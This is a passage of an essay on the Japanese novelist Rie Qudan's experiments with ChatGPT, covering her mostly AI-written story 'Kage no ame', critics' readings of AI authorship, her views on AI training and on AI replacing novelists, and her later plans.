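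In the same issue of *Career Guidance*, Hiroshi Ishida does call AI a partner that walks alongside people, but he also calls it just one of his tools. Ishida coaches a high-school baseball team in Tokyo and asks ChatGPT for training drills. In a game in the summer of 2024, ChatGPT advised making the opposing pitcher throw a lot early on and attacking later. Ishida's players felt they could hit him straight away, so he let them. They lost badly, but he didn't regret trusting them.

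If one person can call the same chatbot both a tool and a partner, the label isn't very informative. It seems more useful to ask who makes the decisions. Ishida makes them for his team, and Qudan made them for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, where she chose what to take from ChatGPT and rewrote most of it. Her private use is harder to classify. She asked ChatGPT to cheer her up and to explain what her editor had meant, which are odd requests to make of a tool, but she came to feel that these exchanges lacked a relationship.

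The word "collaborator" has a similar history. The website nippon.com used "AI as Collaborator" as a heading for part of Itakura's July 2025 interview with Qudan. In the same article, a magazine editor proposes a "collaborative project with AI", and Qudan accepts without calling the AI her collaborator. She hasn't given it a share of the credit for the novel either. *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* carries only her name, although, according to AFP's report in the Taipei Times, books naming ChatGPT as co-author were already on sale through Amazon's self-publishing service when she won the prize.

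In *Career Guidance*, Qudan closed by advising high-school students that in an age of coexisting with AI, they should first get on good terms with themselves, because healthy relationships with others depend on it. Her mention of coexistence describes the world the students will live in and doesn't imply that a chatbot is a partner.

### "Kage no ame"

The editor, who worked for the advertising magazine Kohkoku, proposed reversing the proportions in Qudan's famous remark, with generative AI writing 95% of a short story and Qudan writing 5%. Qudan told Itakura she thought comparing the story with the novel might give the public and herself a clearer idea of AI's part in the novel than her interviews had.

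The story came out in March 2025. *From Writer to Database Operator*, a 2026 conference paper by Puetzer, describes the story's narrator, who seems to be an AI network and reflects on the extinction of humanity. Kohkoku also put the prompts and Qudan's long exchange with the chatbot online, so anyone who reads Japanese can see how the story came about. As of July 2025, the story had no English translation.

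The comparison is imprecise, partly because the novel contained much less AI text than 5%. The percentages also cover only the words in the finished text, and a prompt can determine a story's narrator, subject and ending without adding a word to it. Under the plan, Qudan would write 500 characters of a 10,000-character story. Her prompts could be longer than the whole story and still not be included in her share.

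In *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, the borrowed text went into a chatbot's replies, where flat or evasive prose was in character. AI prose can be excused for much the same reason in a story narrated by a machine after humanity has died out. Neither work shows whether a chatbot could write convincingly as, say, a discouraged novelist walking home from dinner with her editor.

The plan also didn't suit how Qudan normally works. She told Itakura that she never thinks much about the plot in advance. Certain words and phrases come to her first, and she connects the story to her own life as she writes. She woke from a nap with the title "The Horse that Writes Poetry" in her head, then looked for a story to fit it. Someone who has a chatbot write the story must say what she wants before she can discover it through writing, though she can change her mind after seeing a draft.

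In an interview connected with the project, which Itakura quotes, Qudan said, "The AI didn't come up with any ideas far beyond human intelligence." The criticism is milder than it may sound, because hardly any short story by a human contains such ideas, and the remark could be true whether or not the AI's ideas were good by ordinary standards. She may have been answering people who expected something superhuman.

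Three months after the story appeared, Qudan described to Domus her failed attempt to make an AI write from its own desire. The attempt was probably part of the same project, though the dates are the main reason to think so.

### A database operator?

Puetzer thinks that writing with a large language model changes what an author is. She draws on the critic Hiroki Azuma's theory of "database consumption", published in 2001 in a book known in English as *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals*. Azuma described a culture in which stories get their meaning from recombined elements of a shared stock, and no longer from one author's intention. Puetzer applies this to "Kage no ame" and its chat log. In her reading, the model supplies the recombined material and the author becomes a "database operator" who designs prompts, sets constraints and steps in at chosen points.

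Some of Qudan's own remarks fit this well, because she was thinking of AI as a store of what other people have said. She valued ChatGPT's praise of her profession because she took it to be the average human answer, and Thorbecke reports that she spoke highly of AI as a route to collective knowledge.

But a language model isn't literally a database, because it produces new text instead of returning entries that someone put in. A database's operator usually knows what it contains, whereas Qudan was surprised by what ChatGPT gave her, and some of those surprises went into the novel. Puetzer can reply that Azuma's "database" was always partly a metaphor, but the metaphor still makes writing with a model sound more like looking things up than it is.

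The phrase "from writer to" is also open to question, since Qudan recombined existing material before she had a chatbot. "Schoolgirl", in which a 14-year-old broadcasts her thoughts on a video site, updates Osamu Dazai's 1939 story of the same name. Itakura points out that "The Horse that Writes Poetry" is full of the names of famous racehorses and bits of racing commentary. Qudan chose that material and wrote the sentences herself. With "Kage no ame" she still chose, but the AI wrote most of the sentences. That is a real change, but it looks like she lost one part of the job rather than moved to a different one.

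How much Qudan's role shrank depends on what is in the chat log. If she turned down plots, argued over the narrator and had passages redone many times, she worked like a demanding editor or a film director, and Puetzer's term "operator" understates her role. If one carefully built prompt produced nearly everything, the term fits better. Accounts of the process differ. Itakura calls the exchange lengthy, while Oberwinkler writes of "a prompt" that Qudan designed to enable the AI to generate its 95%.

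Oberwinkler sets the story beside the novel for another purpose, to show that Qudan is critical of AI-generated writing. Both can be right, because Puetzer describes what Qudan did and Oberwinkler describes what Qudan thought of the result. Puetzer's argument also applies much better to "Kage no ame" than to *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, because Qudan wrote all but about a page of the novel herself.

### Training on her novels

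In August 2025, Qudan told The Guardian that she wasn't particularly unhappy about her work being used to train AI. She was confident that even if AI copied it, there was a part of her "which nobody can copy".

She didn't say which part. It could be the desire to express herself or the bodily sense of good prose, since she thinks AI lacks both. It could also be rhythm, which she told Itakura is vital in writing. She asked her English translator, Jesse Kirkwood, to put the rhythm of the English first, even if some of the original meaning was lost, and said she wasn't very concerned about accuracy. Since she was comfortable with Kirkwood choosing the English wording, she presumably doesn't think the exact words are what make the writing hers.

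If she meant rhythm, her confidence may be misplaced, because rhythm is a pattern in text and language models learn such patterns. They have not always learned them well. Salman Rushdie said in October 2023 that someone had asked an AI tool for 300 words in his style and got "pure garbage", according to AFP's report on Qudan in the Taipei Times. But that was one request to an early tool, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with her novels.

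According to Thorbecke, the objection that AI companies trained on books without permission or payment had led to dozens of copyright lawsuits in American courts by September 2025. Thorbecke adds that writers also fear for their livelihoods.

Qudan's answer doesn't meet this objection. If a company ought to pay for using a novel, it ought to pay whether or not its model can imitate the novelist. A model can also take away a writer's income without copying what is inimitable about her, if it produces cheap books that enough people like. Qudan has a famous prize and editions in many countries, so she is better protected against this than most writers. A novelist who lives on small advances for genre fiction might reasonably feel less calm.

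Qudan was talking about her own work and feelings. She didn't advise other writers to give up their claims, and "not particularly unhappy" isn't the same as consent. Thorbecke, who admires the novel, thinks writers are right to push for payment but treats that as separate from what they can create with the technology. This distinction seems the best way to reconcile Qudan's relaxed attitude about her individuality with other writers' lawsuits over money.

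### Could AI replace novelists?

The Guardian's interviewer also asked whether she feared that AI would replace human writers. Qudan said such a future might come, but at that time there was "no way" AI could write a better novel than a human author.

Her answer is a bold claim if "a human author" means any published novelist, since plenty of published novels are bad. If she meant good novelists, it was much more plausible in August 2025. Her experience with "Kage no ame" would have supported it, although that was a short story and she had set unusual terms for it.

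Readers' reactions to AI fiction are weaker evidence than they seem, because people generally know who or what wrote it. The month "Kage no ame" appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story of nearly 1,200 words by an unreleased model that he considered good at creative writing. Thorbecke reports that the online reaction was harsh, and that some people traced the story's phrase "democracy of ghosts" to Vladimir Nabokov. Criticism of the borrowing is fair whoever makes it, but the general scorn is harder to assess, since some readers might have liked the same story under a human name.

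A blind comparison avoids that problem. The Chinese contest that Shen Yang entered in 2023 was nearly one, but Shen had cut the AI's text so heavily that the judges were also judging his editing. A short story also doesn't have to sustain its characters, plot and style for hundreds of pages. Success in blind tests of short fiction would show that readers can enjoy AI prose, which is some evidence against Qudan's claim but doesn't refute it.

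Her claim was also about chatbots "right now", in August 2025. They have improved a great deal since then, so her answer is a poor guide to what one could write at the end of 2026.

According to Thorbecke, Qudan told NHK that there is an element of creativity only humans can possess. That sounds like a more permanent limit, but it is compatible with what she told The Guardian. AI might always lack that element and still write novels that most readers prefer, if the element matters less to readers than to writers.

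The question may matter less for Qudan's future than interviewers assume. She had already said that she would want to write even if AI was better at it. She told *Career Guidance* that she ultimately writes novels to communicate with people. A better novel by a machine wouldn't do that for her, though it could leave her with fewer readers.

### The 2026 dialogue

Her most recent known discussion of AI is a two-part dialogue from June 2026 about why people treat AI-made work as taboo. It is on Shincho QUE, a subscription service run by her Japanese publisher, Shinchosha. The other speaker led TEZUKA2023, a project that used AI to make a new instalment of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Black Jack*. An English version of the announcement, PR Times' *【New Subscription 'Shincho QUE'】Why Is AI-Generated Creation Taboo* (2026), gives his name as Satoshi Kurahara, but he is probably the AI researcher Satoshi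 Kurihara. The translation also gets the Japanese title of Qudan's novel wrong, giving it as "Tokyo Jidochien".

Both of them had received a lot of abuse. After Qudan's press conference, people online demanded that she lose the award, and some posts about TEZUKA2023 said that everyone involved should die. In its announcement, Shinchosha asks what besides copyright lies behind such anger, and stresses that AI text filled less than a page of the novel and that humans did the drawing for the manga.

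That is a good defence of these two works, but the announcement doesn't mention "Kage no ame", which is harder to defend because AI was supposed to do nearly all the writing. Someone who thinks AI-made art is wrong in principle might forgive a page of chatbot dialogue and still object to that story. Shinchosha also has a commercial interest, since it publishes the novel and was advertising a subscription at ¥2,400 a month.

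The announcement contains no new statement by Qudan on whether she will use AI. The titles of the two parts suggest a broader conversation, about re-examining humanity from the standpoint of the "non-human" and about AI and people in the 22nd century. (The second title also asks what would happen if "they", presumably AI systems, acquired "Anko", which the translator left in Japanese. The usual meaning is sweet bean paste.)

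### Her plans

Qudan's clearest statement of intent dates from January 2024, when she said she planned to go on using AI "in the writing of my novels", according to the CNN translation quoted in Picciano's blog post *Rie Kudan, winner of a prestigious Japanese literary award, has confirmed ChatGPT*. The other English versions don't mention novels, so the translator may have added the phrase. But she had just won a prize for a novel and was explaining how she wrote it, so she probably meant her fiction.

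She has acted on it once, with "Kage no ame", which was an editor's idea. In her essay on Vietnam, Qudan vows "to keep patiently writing" and mentions a newspaper column she was working on in her hotel room, but she doesn't connect either to AI. She discusses AI there mainly as a topic that excites audiences, and an AI researcher joined her in a three-hour debate at a Hanoi university. None of this commits her to writing with AI again.

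The April 2026 paperback doesn't point to a new experiment with AI either. According to the release carried by Washinmura, Shinchosha added an earlier short story about a female rapper, a conversation between Qudan and the architect Yuko Nagayama, and a commentary by the architect Jun Aoki.

She probably still asks chatbots for advice, since she has no objection to the technology and found its advice useful while writing the novel. She wouldn't be unusual, as Thorbecke cites an informal survey of 1,200 authors in which 45% said they used generative AI to help with their work. She seems less likely to produce another story written mostly by AI, because she took on the first to answer a question about the novel and wasn't much impressed by the AI's ideas. Both predictions are inferences from what she has done, and a good proposal from another editor could easily lead to another such story.

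She has said more about the subjects that interest her. When World Literature Today asked which cultural trend had caught her attention, she mentioned cutting-edge technology and especially the pursuit of immortality, which she had seen in a Netflix documentary about a man trying not to age. She predicts that literature will lose or change its value if people stop dying, and she wonders what kind of literature they would write then. Several of her novels have been about death, but she didn't say that she was planning one about immortality, or that she would use a chatbot to write it.
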